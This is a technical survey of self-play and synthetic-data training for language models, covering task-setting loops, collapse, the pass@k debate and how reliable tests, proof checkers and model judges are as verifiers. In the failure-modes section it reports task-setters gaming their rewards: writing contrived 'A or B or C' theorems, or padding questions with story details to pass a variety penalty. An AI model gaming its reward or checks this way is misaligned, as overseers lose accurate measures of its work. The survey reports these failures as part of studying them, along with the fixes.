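| 25% or 75% | 90% |
| 50% | 99% |

*The Chase Is the Curriculum, the Capture Anchors the Credit* (Yu, Chen and Tan, 2026) proves that the expected strength of the learning signal (the sum of the squared advantages) is proportional to the chance in the right-hand column. The expected signal is therefore strongest when the model succeeds in exactly half of its attempts. The peak is quite flat, so a problem that the model solves a quarter of the time is nearly as useful. Problems far too hard or far too easy waste most of the computing power spent on them, which is why systems that write their own tasks reward tasks of medium difficulty.

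### Games and proofs

A player that faces an exact copy of itself wins as often as it loses, however strong it gets, so self-play in games automatically sets the right difficulty.

AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Science* in 2018, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. It started with a randomly initialised network and the rules, but no human games. Before each move, a search explored possible continuations, using the network to decide which ones to examine. The network then learned to predict which moves the search preferred and who won the game. The search usually chose better moves than the network would have chosen alone, so the network could improve by imitating it. AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155 games,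 lost 6 and drew the rest.

The rules of chess provide an endless supply of positions and also determine who has won. In mathematics, the proof language Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but it can't supply problems worth proving. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, another DeepMind system. Its training problems came from a language model that translated about a million human-written problems into some 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements and learned from the proofs that Lean accepted. When it met a very hard problem, it generated many variants and trained on those before trying again.

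AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. It generated most of the proofs it learned from itself. However, its training started from human text and some human-written Lean proofs, so it relied on people more than AlphaZero did.

### Absolute Zero and R-Zero

Language models that set their own tasks need a substitute for the rules of the game. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used Python. A single model acts as both task-setter and solver, and every task involves a program, an input and an output. Take a program that doubles a number and adds 3. Given the input 5, it returns 13. The system can make three kinds of task from this:

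- Show the program and the input 5, and ask for the output.
- Show the program and the output 13, and ask for an input that produces it.
- Show several pairs of inputs and outputs, and ask for the program.

Python runs each proposed program before it becomes a task and rejects those that crash, use certain risky software packages or give different outputs on two runs. Python also checks the solver's answers, so neither check relies on a model.

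The task-setter's reward is zero for a task that the solver always or never solves, and 1 minus the solver's success rate for any other task. The reward is therefore highest for the hardest tasks that the solver sometimes solves, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as a preference for moderate difficulty. With eight attempts, the reward is 0.875 for a task solved once and 0.5 for a task solved four times.

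The method raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in code from 56.6% to 61.6% on coding tests and from 23.9% to 39.1% on maths tests, although this stage trained it only on code tasks. Its combined average was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model trained on human-selected problems. The maths gain looks smaller beside the 37.0% scored by Qwen's ordinary instruction-tuned model of the same size. "Zero data" refers only to this stage of training, because the starting model had already been trained on a great deal of human code and text.

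*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) did without Python as well. It made two copies of a base model (a model that has only been pretrained) and trained one to set maths questions and the other to answer them. A newly invented question has no known answer, so the solver answers it ten times and its most common answer becomes the label. The task-setter earns the most reward when half of the answers match that label, and it loses reward for questions that resemble others in the same batch.

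The updated task-setter then writes 8,000 questions. The researchers keep those on which between three and seven of the ten answers agree, and train the solver to give the majority answer. After three rounds, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had gained about 7 points on maths tests and nearly 5 on general reasoning tests. Without the agreement filter, the general reasoning average fell from 31.2% to 26.7%, close to the model's score before this training.

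### Documents, tools and environments

A model that generates questions without source material is limited to information it already contains. SPICE gives the task-setter passages from a large collection of documents and draws the answers from them. The solver is not given the passage, so a question can be hard for it even though the text contains the answer. *R-Few*, the method in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), keeps R-Zero's loop but gives the task-setter a few human-written examples and mixes human-written questions into the training set. *Agent0* also trains two copies of one model against each other, and adds software tools so that tasks can take several steps.

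*Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these methods on the same base models. The paper's own system, DiagEvo, records the solver's recurring mistakes and has the task-setter write questions that target them. Another system, DARC, uses documents, explicit difficulty levels and a teacher that can see the source text. The scores below are averages over nine tests of maths and general reasoning.

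| Method | What it uses besides the model's own output | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | | 41.8 | 50.0 |
| Absolute Zero | Python | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| R-Zero | Nothing | 47.9 | 53.8 |
| SPICE | Documents | 50.2 | 53.9 |
| R-Few | Some human examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| DARC | Documents, difficulty levels | 52.2 | 56.3 |
| DiagEvo | A separate model that diagnoses mistakes | 53.5 | 57.4 |

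Outside material seems to help, but these numbers are less reliable than they look. Wei and colleagues took the scores for Absolute Zero, SPICE, R-Few and DARC from the DARC paper. They ran R-Zero themselves and measured a gain of 0.1 points for the 4-billion-parameter model on AMC, a set of competition problems, while the R-Zero paper reported a gain of 11.6. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, they scored the untrained model at 72.4%, compared with 87.8% in the R-Zero paper, so the gain they measured is about four times as large. How a researcher prompts the base model can evidently matter more than the choice between two self-play methods. DiagEvo's diagnosing model has also been through full post-training, which makes it a kind of teacher for a solver that has not.

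Self-play is harder when a task involves many actions in a changing environment, because the task-setter may not know what is possible. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) has the task-setter explore first. In AppWorld, a simulated set of phone apps, it might look through someone's messages and payments, announce a task, carry it out, and then write the final instruction. The system saves the state of the apps at the end and at any intermediate steps the task-setter marks. It then resets the environment and gives the solver only the instruction. A solver that reaches the same final state gets full reward, and one that fails gets partial credit for the intermediate states it reached.

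When all eight attempts in a group fail and earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. Partial credit gives more reward to any attempts that got further, so the model can learn from the difference. By the end of training on AppWorld, about 22% of attempts earned no reward, compared with 39% in a version without intermediate steps.

| Success rate (%) | ALFWorld (household tasks), 4B | ScienceWorld (experiments), 4B | AppWorld, 30B |
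|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 17.1 | 7.0 | 25.2 |
| R-Zero, adapted | 24.3 | 24.8 | 47.3 |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.1 | 42.9 | 59.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on human tasks | 95.7 | 49.6 | 62.7 |
| Explorer-Zero, then human tasks | 98.6 | 63.3 | 69.2 |

Human-written tasks still give better results than self-made ones, but on AppWorld the difference is only 3 points, and that benchmark's data took its developers five months to build. The last row is the most useful for a developer who already has human-written tasks, although that model also trained for 200 more steps than the one in the row above. People also built all three environments, and each environment limits how varied its tasks can be.

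Writing an essay or giving advice leaves no final state to compare. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, tried to do without any check. The task-setter writes a question together with a hint. The other model answers without the hint, and the system measures how much less likely each token of that answer becomes once the model sees the hint:

shift = average over tokens of [log P(token | question) − log P(token | question and hint)]

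The task-setter's reward rises with this shift. The answering model then learns to prefer the answer it gives with the hint to the one it gives without it. This step uses only the half of the answer pairs with smaller shifts, because very large shifts made training unstable in the paper's analysis. The paper reports gains of up to 3.7 points on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended answers, and 5.2 points on the AIME 2025 maths competition, which has only 30 problems.

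G-Zero doesn't check whether the hint improves the answer. A confident but misleading hint would also shift the answer, and the paper's mathematical guarantee assumes that such cases are rare. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) observe that the strongest demonstrated self-improvement comes from systems with the strongest checks. They rank formal verifiers as the strongest check and a model's assessment of itself as the weakest. The comparison above doesn't clearly follow this pattern, since R-Zero did slightly better with votes than Absolute Zero did with Python. But R-Zero practised on maths and Absolute Zero on code, and more than half of the tests were maths.

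### How the loops fail

Gains from these loops usually stop early. In the R-Zero experiments, a model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after one round and then got worse, while a 4-billion-parameter model improved for three rounds before declining. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) shows the same pattern in another method that trains on a model's own labels. A 7-billion-parameter maths model's score rose from 45.3% to 50.6% in three rounds, and further rounds added little or lowered it.

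One cause is a lack of variety in the tasks. Yu and colleagues asked four leading models for 1,000 tasks each, without giving them examples. They estimated how many distinct kinds of task each set contained, and the highest estimate was about 12. Prompts that drew on a set of 175 human-written tasks raised the figure to 29. Penalties for repetition also help, but they don't guarantee useful variety. Removing R-Zero's penalty lowered its solver's maths score by more than 3 points. However, Wei and colleagues show a task-setter that lengthened its questions by adding story details without changing the mathematics.

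Rewarding difficulty can also produce useless tasks. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, trained a Lean prover for much longer than earlier projects had. Their task-setter writes easier theorems related to ones the solver cannot yet prove. When its reward depended only on the solver's success rate, it drifted towards long, contrived statements, more than 80% of which ended in conclusions of the form "A or B or C". These were hard enough to earn a reward but taught the solver little about the original theorems.

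Bailey and colleagues fixed this by adding a third copy of the model, the guide, which scores each new theorem for relevance and clarity. The task-setter's reward is the difficulty score multiplied by the guide's score. With the guide, the share of "or" conclusions stayed close to the share in the original problems. The researchers still read generated theorems from a long trial run themselves, and wrote the guide's instructions based on the faults they found.

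When majority voting labels a question with a mistake that many of the model's attempts share, training on that label makes the next vote even more one-sided. High agreement alone therefore can't show whether the model has learned the right answer or settled on a wrong one. DiagEvo drops questions on which the two most popular answers are nearly tied, which removes doubtful labels but leaves the mistakes that nearly all the attempts share.

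### What keeps a loop stable

Researchers have mostly responded to these failures by designing better rewards. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the choice of tasks that enter the training set matters more. It used a loop much like Absolute Zero's, in which a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model writes Python programs and predicts their outputs. It compared a strict filter, which admitted a program only if it ran and gave the same output twice, with admitting anything the system could read.

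The experiment combined each setting with two kinds of reward for the solver, one for matching the true output and one for agreeing with its other attempts. It was then repeated in a tiny made-up language where every valid expression has exactly one whole-number result.

| Filter on tasks | Solver's reward | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the made-up language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
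| Strict | True output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Strict | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 to 0.63 |
| None | True output | below 0.01 | 0.50 to 0.58 |
| None | Agreement | below 0.01 | 0.18 to 0.38 |

(The ranges cover different rewards for the task-setter.)

With the strict filter, every version learned, including those that rewarded the solver only for agreeing with itself. Without the filter, every Python version ended up far worse than the untrained model, for reasons that depended on the solver's reward. When the solver was rewarded for agreement, its attempts converged within about 200 training steps on shared answers that were almost all wrong. When it was rewarded for matching the true output, the training set filled up with programs that had no single true output because their results changed from run to run.

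The made-up language separates the two causes because it cannot produce ambiguous programs. In that language, rewarding true outputs kept the model at roughly its starting level even without a filter, while rewarding agreement still made it worse. A stable loop therefore needs tasks with definite answers, and if nothing ensures that, a reward tied to the truth can't make up for it. Pu and colleagues conclude that the filter matters more than the reward, which is right for their experiments. But the filter relies on running the code, so their result is not evidence that agreement is a safe reward when nothing outside the model can check the tasks.

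They also let some of the rejected programs through. When they let 5% through, the solver's agreement with itself began to diverge from its real accuracy in training, but its accuracy on the main test hardly changed (0.674 to 0.668). That test accuracy was 0.651 at 20% and 0.004 at 40%. A developer watching only a broader average over several tests would have missed the collapse, because that average still looked normal at 40%.

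Another run used the strict filter for 150 steps and then let 5% through. Accuracy fell to 0.481 by step 500, compared with 0.686 under the strict filter. Oddly, this did more damage than letting 5% through from the start, though the difference may partly reflect variation between single runs.

Even with a strict filter, the loop eventually stalls. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the task-setter's proposals were both valid and suitably difficult, and progress stopped once the solver had used up the older tasks. Letting in more invalid programs did not help. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding outside tasks, which is consistent with the advantage of SPICE and R-Few over R-Zero.

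### New ability, or the same solutions more often?

Reinforcement learning rewards solutions the model has already produced. This raises the question of whether it can teach the model to solve new problems or only to solve the same ones more reliably.

Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model makes *n* attempts at a problem and *c* are correct, the standard estimate of pass@k for that problem is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k with a large *k* shows which problems the model can solve even occasionally.

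Training can raise a model's score when it gets one attempt per problem but lower its score when it gets many. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving any problem in a test on each attempt, while its trained version solves 70% of the problems on every attempt and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 70% and the base model about 5%. With 128 attempts, the base model solves nearly every problem at least once, while the trained model still solves 70%.

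In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models when they compared base models of up to 32 billion parameters with versions trained on verifiable rewards. The trained models did better with few attempts per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of science and maths problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts.

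A model with hundreds of attempts may reach the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They also found that the base model already assigned a fair probability to the trained model's solutions. By contrast, training on solutions from a stronger teacher model widened the range of problems a model could solve.

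Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA reached a different conclusion in *ProRL* (2025). They thought earlier training runs had been too short and too narrow, so they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on maths, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following, with periodic resets to keep training stable. The trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model could not solve in any number of attempts. The gains in pass@k were largest on tasks where the starting model was weakest. On some maths tests, where the starting model was already strong, they found the same narrowing that Yue and colleagues had reported.

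The two results are compatible. Short training on familiar kinds of problem mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, while long training on unfamiliar kinds can do more.

The experiment by Bailey and colleagues is a useful 2026 test because Lean rules out lucky guesses. Over more than 230 rounds, their 7-billion-parameter prover made more than 1,800 attempts at each of about 3,300 theorems, while also practising on theorems it had set itself. It solved more of them than repeated sampling without training did, and its projected ceiling was 7% higher than with reinforcement learning alone. In this experiment, training on self-made tasks did let the model solve more problems with a realistic amount of compute. The model had already been through large-scale reinforcement learning in Lean, so the result doesn't show what the original base model could have done.

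The small prover solved more of the theorems than a related model with 671 billion parameters, but this headline comparison is less informative because the large model had only four attempts at each theorem.

The objection that a solution was "already in the base model" also becomes weak when the number of attempts is large enough. A player who moves at random could, in principle, play a perfect game of chess. AlphaZero started from roughly that level, and each round of training made good moves a little more frequent, which the next round built on. It would be wrong to say that AlphaZero had only learned to play its existing games more often. Yue and colleagues accept that an astronomical number of attempts would prove nothing, and limit their claim to hundreds or thousands. Whether repeated rounds of training can take a language model far beyond that range depends on whether the process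 keeps finding new problems that the model can sometimes solve.

### Results beyond the human examples

By late 2026, models had produced answers that were not in any human example. In October, Alman and Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which refutes two assumptions that computer scientists had long relied on. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. The obvious methods take time proportional to about *n*², and computer scientists assumed that no method could lower the exponent. The other problem, APSP, is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, and they assumed that its exponent could not be lower than 3. The new algorithms lower the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

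These savings currently have no practical use, but many proofs that other problems are hard depend on the two assumptions. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, according to a note by Vassilevska Williams, and the two authors then simplified and strengthened it. The model cannot have copied the proof from its training data, because nobody had written one before.

This is not an isolated case. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. Counterexamples, which a model might find by trying many candidates, made up only about a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems.

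So models can now give better answers than the human examples they learned from, at least in fields where a proof can show that an answer is correct. It is much less clear how much of this comes from synthetic data, because Anthropic has not published the training recipe for the model behind the 3SUM proof. Self-made tasks and verified solutions may have been essential, but a larger model, better human data or a long search on the problem itself could also explain a good part of the result. Without the recipe, or a comparison model trained without synthetic data, outsiders cannot separate these causes.

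## Checking generated data with tests, proofs and model judges

Most of these training loops depend on a verifier, which can waste correct items by rejecting them or let the student learn mistakes by accepting wrong ones. The true-accept rate is the share of correct items that the verifier accepts, and the false-accept rate is the share of wrong items that it accepts.

### Matching the final answer

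The easiest check compares a solution's final answer with a known answer. If the known answer is correct, a match shows that the final answer is correct, but the reasoning behind it may still be wrong.

Programs that compare answers with a key also reject many correct answers because of their wording or layout. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), rule-based matching recognised fewer than 60% of the correct answers on WebInstruct-Verified, a dataset whose answers come in many formats. *TinyV* (2025) traces such failures mainly to ordinary language in the answer or the key. For example, a program might miss that "a quarter to four" means 3:45. In reinforcement learning, a correct attempt that is rejected earns no reward, so training makes the model less likely to produce it again.

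Models can also reach the right answer by bad reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) collected 32 questions for which every correct answer from a baseline model came from an invalid solution. Stronger models also gave invalid solutions to these questions, in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The questions were chosen to provoke the problem, so the usual rate is presumably much lower.

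*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines 24 solutions that had a correct answer but an error somewhere in the reasoning. The error undermined the argument for the answer in only two of them. One question was whether a violin's resonance frequency rises or falls when the player fits a mute. The model answered that it falls because the amplitude falls. Amplitude is the wrong quantity, but the frequency does also fall.

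A second model that reads the reasoning still misses many of these errors. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) reports an experiment in which three model judges assessed 720 solutions with planted errors. Errors that left the final answer intact hardly lowered the acceptance rate. Two of the judges were far stricter when the final answer was wrong, but one of those two accepted 54% of solutions when the researchers carried the wrong value through every step. That judge seems to have checked for consistency more than correctness. *EngTrace* (2025) reports that, on engineering problems, an arithmetic check and a model judge together found fewer than half of the flawed steps in solutions with correct answers.

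Checking answers against a key also works only if the problem makes sense. A generator of synthetic tasks can write an impossible problem and still supply a number as its answer. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) pairs consistent engineering problems with flawed versions that a model should decline to answer. Three recent models each rejected between 23 and 28 of the 30 flawed versions, while a filter that only compared numbers would have caught none of them.

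### Test suites

A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Passing shows that the program works on those inputs. Much of the evidence on what tests miss comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses developer-written tests to grade the fixes, or patches, that models write for real bug reports.

*Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a bug in the web framework Django involving a function that makes special characters safe to display on a web page. The developers' tests check that function's output, but none runs a second function that processes web addresses and depends on that output. A patch can therefore fix the first function, leave the second one broken and still pass the tests.

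In *SWE-Proof* (2026), an adversarial auditor tried to write new tests that the developers' own fix would pass and the model's patch would fail. The auditor succeeded for 26.8% of the patches that had passed every original test.

However, a patch can behave differently from the developers' fix without being wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) discusses an earlier audit, PatchDiff, of 877 patches that had passed. Running all the available developer tests showed that 68 were wrong. Newly generated tests flagged 260 as behaving differently from the reference fix. Reviewers examined 77 of the flagged patches and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51. Sometimes the right behaviour was unclear, or the reference fix had changed something incidentally. The 26.8% probably includes some patches of this kind.

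The developers' tests sometimes reject a correct patch, although *SWE-ABS* (2026) calls them necessary but insufficient, meaning that a correct patch must at least pass them. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a task in which a program's help message omitted one of its options. A fix that added the option to the printed message earned no reward, because the test also required the function to return the message as a string instead of printing it.

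### Proof checkers

A proof checker establishes that a conclusion follows from its assumptions in every case, but not that the formal statement is the one its author intended. For example, if a model translates a problem about primes into a statement about "an even prime greater than 2", the checker will accept a proof that this number equals 7, because no such number exists and any conclusion about it therefore follows.

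How much a mistranslated theorem matters depends on how its proof is used. A prover such as AlphaProof can still learn from a valid proof of a mistranslated theorem, unless the mistake makes the theorem trivial. But if a pipeline uses the proof to certify an answer to the original question, it can accept a wrong answer.

Formal statements can also specify what a program should do. *SWE-Proof* compares formal specifications with structured English ones. When the models wrote their own specifications, extra tests lowered the average pass rate by 27.0 points with English specifications and by 0.1 points with formal ones. This is mild evidence that the models' formal specifications captured the intended behaviour, at least for patches that also passed the original tests.

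### Agreement among samples

A pipeline without an answer key, a test or a proof can use majority voting instead, as R-Zero does. Agreement shows that the model is consistent, but more votes help only if the right answer is already the most common one. If 30% of attempts are right and 40% give the same wrong answer, a single attempt has a 30% chance of being right, while a vote among thousands of attempts will almost always choose that wrong answer.

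A model judge avoids this problem by assessing each answer against written criteria, and it can assess work that has no single right answer. But its approval shows only that another model accepted the answer.

### How much of the accepted data is correct

Let *p* be the share of generated items that are correct, *a* the verifier's true-accept rate and *b* its false-accept rate. Out of all the generated items, a share *pa* are correct and accepted, and a share (1 − *p*)*b* are wrong and accepted. Therefore:

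correct share of accepted items = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct items and 10% of wrong ones. If a generator gets 200 of 1,000 items right, the verifier accepts 180 of those and 80 of the 800 wrong ones, so 69% of the accepted items are correct. On harder problems, the generator might get only 20 of 1,000 right. The verifier then accepts 18 correct items and 98 wrong ones, so only 16% of the resulting training set is correct.

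| Generator's accuracy | Correct share, if 10% of wrong items pass | Correct share, if 1% of wrong items pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 20% | 69% | 96% |
| 10% | 50% | 91% |
| 2% | 16% | 65% |

A developer who tests the verifier on a set that is half correct will see 90% and may expect the same on the hard problems where new training data would be most valuable.

Filtering multiplies the odds that an item is correct by *a*/*b*, which is 9 for this verifier. At 2% accuracy the odds start at 1 to 49, so *a*/*b* would have to be 441 for 90% of the accepted items to be correct. That means a false-accept rate of about 0.2%. Proof checkers can plausibly achieve this for the proofs themselves, but the test suites and model judges described here have much higher rates.

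### How good an imperfect verifier has to be

Some wrong items will get through almost any filter, so the practical issue is how many a student can tolerate. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked this out for a simple case, in which every item has one of two labels, a linear classifier learns from the accepted items, and the supply of data is unlimited. The classifier becomes perfect if the generator's error rate is below

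1 / (1 + *b*/*a*)

and perfectly wrong if it is above. This is the same as requiring more than half of the accepted labels to be correct. With two labels, a wrong one pushes the classifier in exactly the opposite direction from a right one, so with enough data the majority wins. For the verifier in the example above, the threshold is an error rate of 90%. It is good enough for a generator that is right 20% of the time, but not for one that is right 2% of the time. With no verifier at all, the threshold is 50%.

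Feng and colleagues tested the idea on a task with many possible answers, computing the eigenvalues of small matrices (a standard calculation in linear algebra). They trained a network on 200,000 correct examples, and about 20% of its answers were then within 1% of the correct values. They used this network to label millions of new matrices. Artificial verifiers kept all the right answers and a chosen fraction of the wrong ones, and the researchers trained new networks on the answers that were kept.

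Networks trained on 10 million unfiltered answers were less accurate than the generator, while those trained on perfectly filtered answers were nearly twice as accurate as it. The networks matched the generator when the filter let through roughly half of the wrong answers. Only about a third of the accepted answers were correct at that point, so the majority rule was too pessimistic for this task. This is probably because most of the wrong answers were near misses, since two-thirds of the generator's answers were within 2% of the truth.

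A second experiment shows that a model that writes better summaries is not necessarily better at selecting them. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on an eighth of a set of news articles with human summaries, had it summarise all the articles, and compared ways of choosing which summaries to train on. Keeping those closest to the human summaries worked best, and training on the top eighth chosen this way produced a better model than training on all the human summaries. Keeping the summaries that were most predictable to Llama-2 also produced a better model than the one that generated them. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but using it to select summaries worked about as well as choosing at random.

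In such cases, a developer can use the theory to test each candidate verifier before training, by estimating *a* and *b* on a small labelled sample. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, the threshold calculated this way correlated closely with the trained models' performance.

### When a model checks its own answers

The eigenvalue network also shows how much a generator can gain from a good verifier. When it produced 50 candidate answers for each matrix, the candidate it ranked highest was right for only 19% of matrices, but at least one of the 50 was right for 60%.

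*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how much of this potential language models can realise by checking their own work. It defines the generation-verification gap as the average score of a generator's answers after filtering minus the average score before. For a single problem with a yes-or-no filter, the gap is the correct share from the formula above minus *p*. In the example with 20% accuracy, the gap is 69 − 20 = 49 points. The paper also uses a relative gap, which divides the gain by the room left for improvement. In the same example, the relative gap is 49/80, or about 61%.

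They had base models of up to 72 billion parameters answer each question 128 times and then score their own answers. On school and competition maths, the smallest models gained nothing from this. With the more reliable scoring methods, the relative gap grew steadily with the computing power used in pretraining. Other tasks gave a different picture, as these results for Qwen-2 models show:

| | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
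|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia: accuracy before filtering (%) | 13.9 | 29.1 | 41.5 |
| Trivia: gain from filtering (points) | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 4×4 sudoku: accuracy before filtering (%) | 0.6 | 2.1 | 8.8 |
| 4×4 sudoku: gain from filtering (points) | 0.0 | −0.1 | 17.0 |

Filtering does almost nothing for trivia, because recognising the right answer takes the same knowledge as giving it. Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, yet filtering helped only the largest model. Even when a task is easier to check than to solve, a particular model may be unable to check the answers.

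Song and colleagues also varied the generator and the verifier separately. Larger verifiers increased the gap, while larger generators reduced it, because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot. The same verifier's false-accept rate can therefore rise as the generator improves.

Combining checks helped somewhat. Keeping only the answers that passed three kinds of self-check gave the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 a gain of 3.7 points on maths, compared with 2.5 for the best single check. If the checks' errors were independent, their *a*/*b* ratios would multiply and the improvement could be much larger.

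When the models trained on answers they had approved themselves, the gap fell to nearly zero within two or three rounds, whatever the model's size. These were base models from 2024, and today's reasoning models probably check their work much better. But a model that checks itself still adds no new information, which is the reason for the plateau.

### When stricter checking backfires

An outside verifier adds new information. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* argues that this information lets a person or a better model, acting as verifier, keep repeated training from degrading a model. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, worked out in detail what happens when the verifier is as good as possible and the model is very simple.

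Their model is a linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of an item's features. Because it learned from a limited number of real examples, its weights are slightly wrong. It answers new items by adding random noise of scale σ to its predictions. An oracle verifier, which knows every true value, accepts an answer if

|generated answer − true value| ≤ δ

and gives no other feedback. The model then updates its weights to fit the accepted answers. In full fine-tuning it updates all of them, and in partial fine-tuning some stay frozen.

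A moderate amount of noise can reduce the final error. Suppose the true value is 10, the model predicts 8, and δ is 0.5. Without noise, the model always answers 8 and the verifier rejects it. Only items the model already gets nearly right can pass, so the update changes little. With noise of scale 2, some answers land close to 10, and the ones that pass move the model's predictions closer to the truth. With far more noise, few answers pass and the update becomes less reliable. Sheen and Zhou compare the noise to a language model's sampling temperature, the setting that controls how varied its answers are.

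Stricter checking can also make the model worse. Under partial fine-tuning, the error first falls and then rises as δ shrinks and the check becomes stricter. A small δ makes the accepted answers more accurate but leaves fewer of them, so mistakes in the frozen weights distort the update more. Whether or not any weights are frozen, strict checking combined with little noise favours items that the model already handles well. A language model trained on its own verified solutions could be affected in the same way, because most of those solutions will come from problems it finds easy.

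Repeated rounds can remove most of the original error if the check is tight compared with the noise. Under full fine-tuning, Sheen and Zhou prove that each round multiplies the part of the squared error that comes from the original model by at most

(2/9) × (δ/σ)⁴

so this part shrinks geometrically. The proof requires large batches, an initial error no larger than the noise scale, and a ratio δ/σ below a constant that they do not calculate. If a ratio of one half is low enough, each round leaves at most 1/72 of that part. Random error from the finite number of generated answers remains, and larger batches reduce it. If the check is loose, the number of rounds needed to cut the original error by a given proportion grows at least as fast as (δ/σ)².

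These results assume an oracle that never misjudges an answer, normally distributed features and noise, and a true relationship that is linear. Sheen and Zhou relaxed some of these assumptions in a test on real data, predicting how similar people rate two sentences on a scale from 0 to 5. They fitted a linear model on top of a fixed language encoder, and the verifier accepted generated scores close to the human ones. The error was again lowest at a middling threshold and noise level, this time with full as well as partial fine-tuning. Human ratings are themselves noisy, which may be part of the reason. The work doesn't establish a specific setting for language models, but it is a good reason to test several thresholds instead of assuming that the strictest is best.

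### How reliable model judges are now

Outside mathematics and code, the verifier is usually another model. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tested how well models notice flaws in research plans. They took experiments from prominent machine-learning papers and had a model write each one as a proposal. A model then planted one flaw in a copy, for example by letting information from the test set leak into training. The typical proposal was about 1,050 words long, and the edit changed 2% of them. A model judge saw both versions and had to choose the sounder one.

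The benchmark has 1,858 such pairs, and each judge saw every pair in both orders. Anthropic's Opus 5 chose the sound version both times for 77.9% of pairs, where guessing would give 25%. The older Opus 4.6 was right in about 66% of individual showings, but in both orders for only 43% of pairs. When a model was right in just one order, it was usually the order that put the sound version first. A pipeline can detect this inconsistency by running each comparison in both orders, which doubles the compute.

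The model judges often identified the flaw but treated it as acceptable. One preferred a design with a minor leak because the proposal disclosed it, and another accepted a method as valid because it was common practice. On a harder subset, two models did better when the prompt stated that one design was flawed, and better still when it named the type of flaw. This suggests that written criteria should list specific faults instead of requiring a general verdict on quality.

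Filtering training data usually means assessing one item at a time, which is harder. When the judges scored each proposal separately from 0 to 100, Opus 5 was still the best, but it scored the sound version higher in only 68.8% of pairs. This figure can't be converted directly into acceptance rates, but as a rough guide, a judge that accepted 69% of sound proposals and 31% of flawed ones would raise the share of sound proposals from 20% to 36%.

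Some of the measured errors are due to mistakes in the benchmark. Ebadian and colleagues had graduate-level reviewers check a sample, and estimate from it that 86% of the pairs contain a real and consequential flaw. The figure was only 66% among the reviewed pairs that three top models all got wrong. The researchers had also removed pairs that a panel of models found easy, which lowers the scores. On the other hand, real proposals may be harder to judge, because they can have several interacting weaknesses and come without a nearly identical sound version for comparison.

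*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) compared a model judge with human experts on open-ended business advice. Forty-seven professionals wrote 413 tasks based on cases from their own careers, and each task had a checklist of points a good answer should cover. Six models answered every task, and two experts graded each answer without knowing which model had written it. Grading took more than 4,000 hours. DeepSeek's V4-Pro then graded the same answers with the same rubric and checklists.

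| Model | Rubric (1 to 5), experts | Rubric, model judge | Checklist met, experts | Checklist met, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 | 61.9% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 4.11 | 58.4% | 51.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 3.86 | 51.5% | 47.1% |
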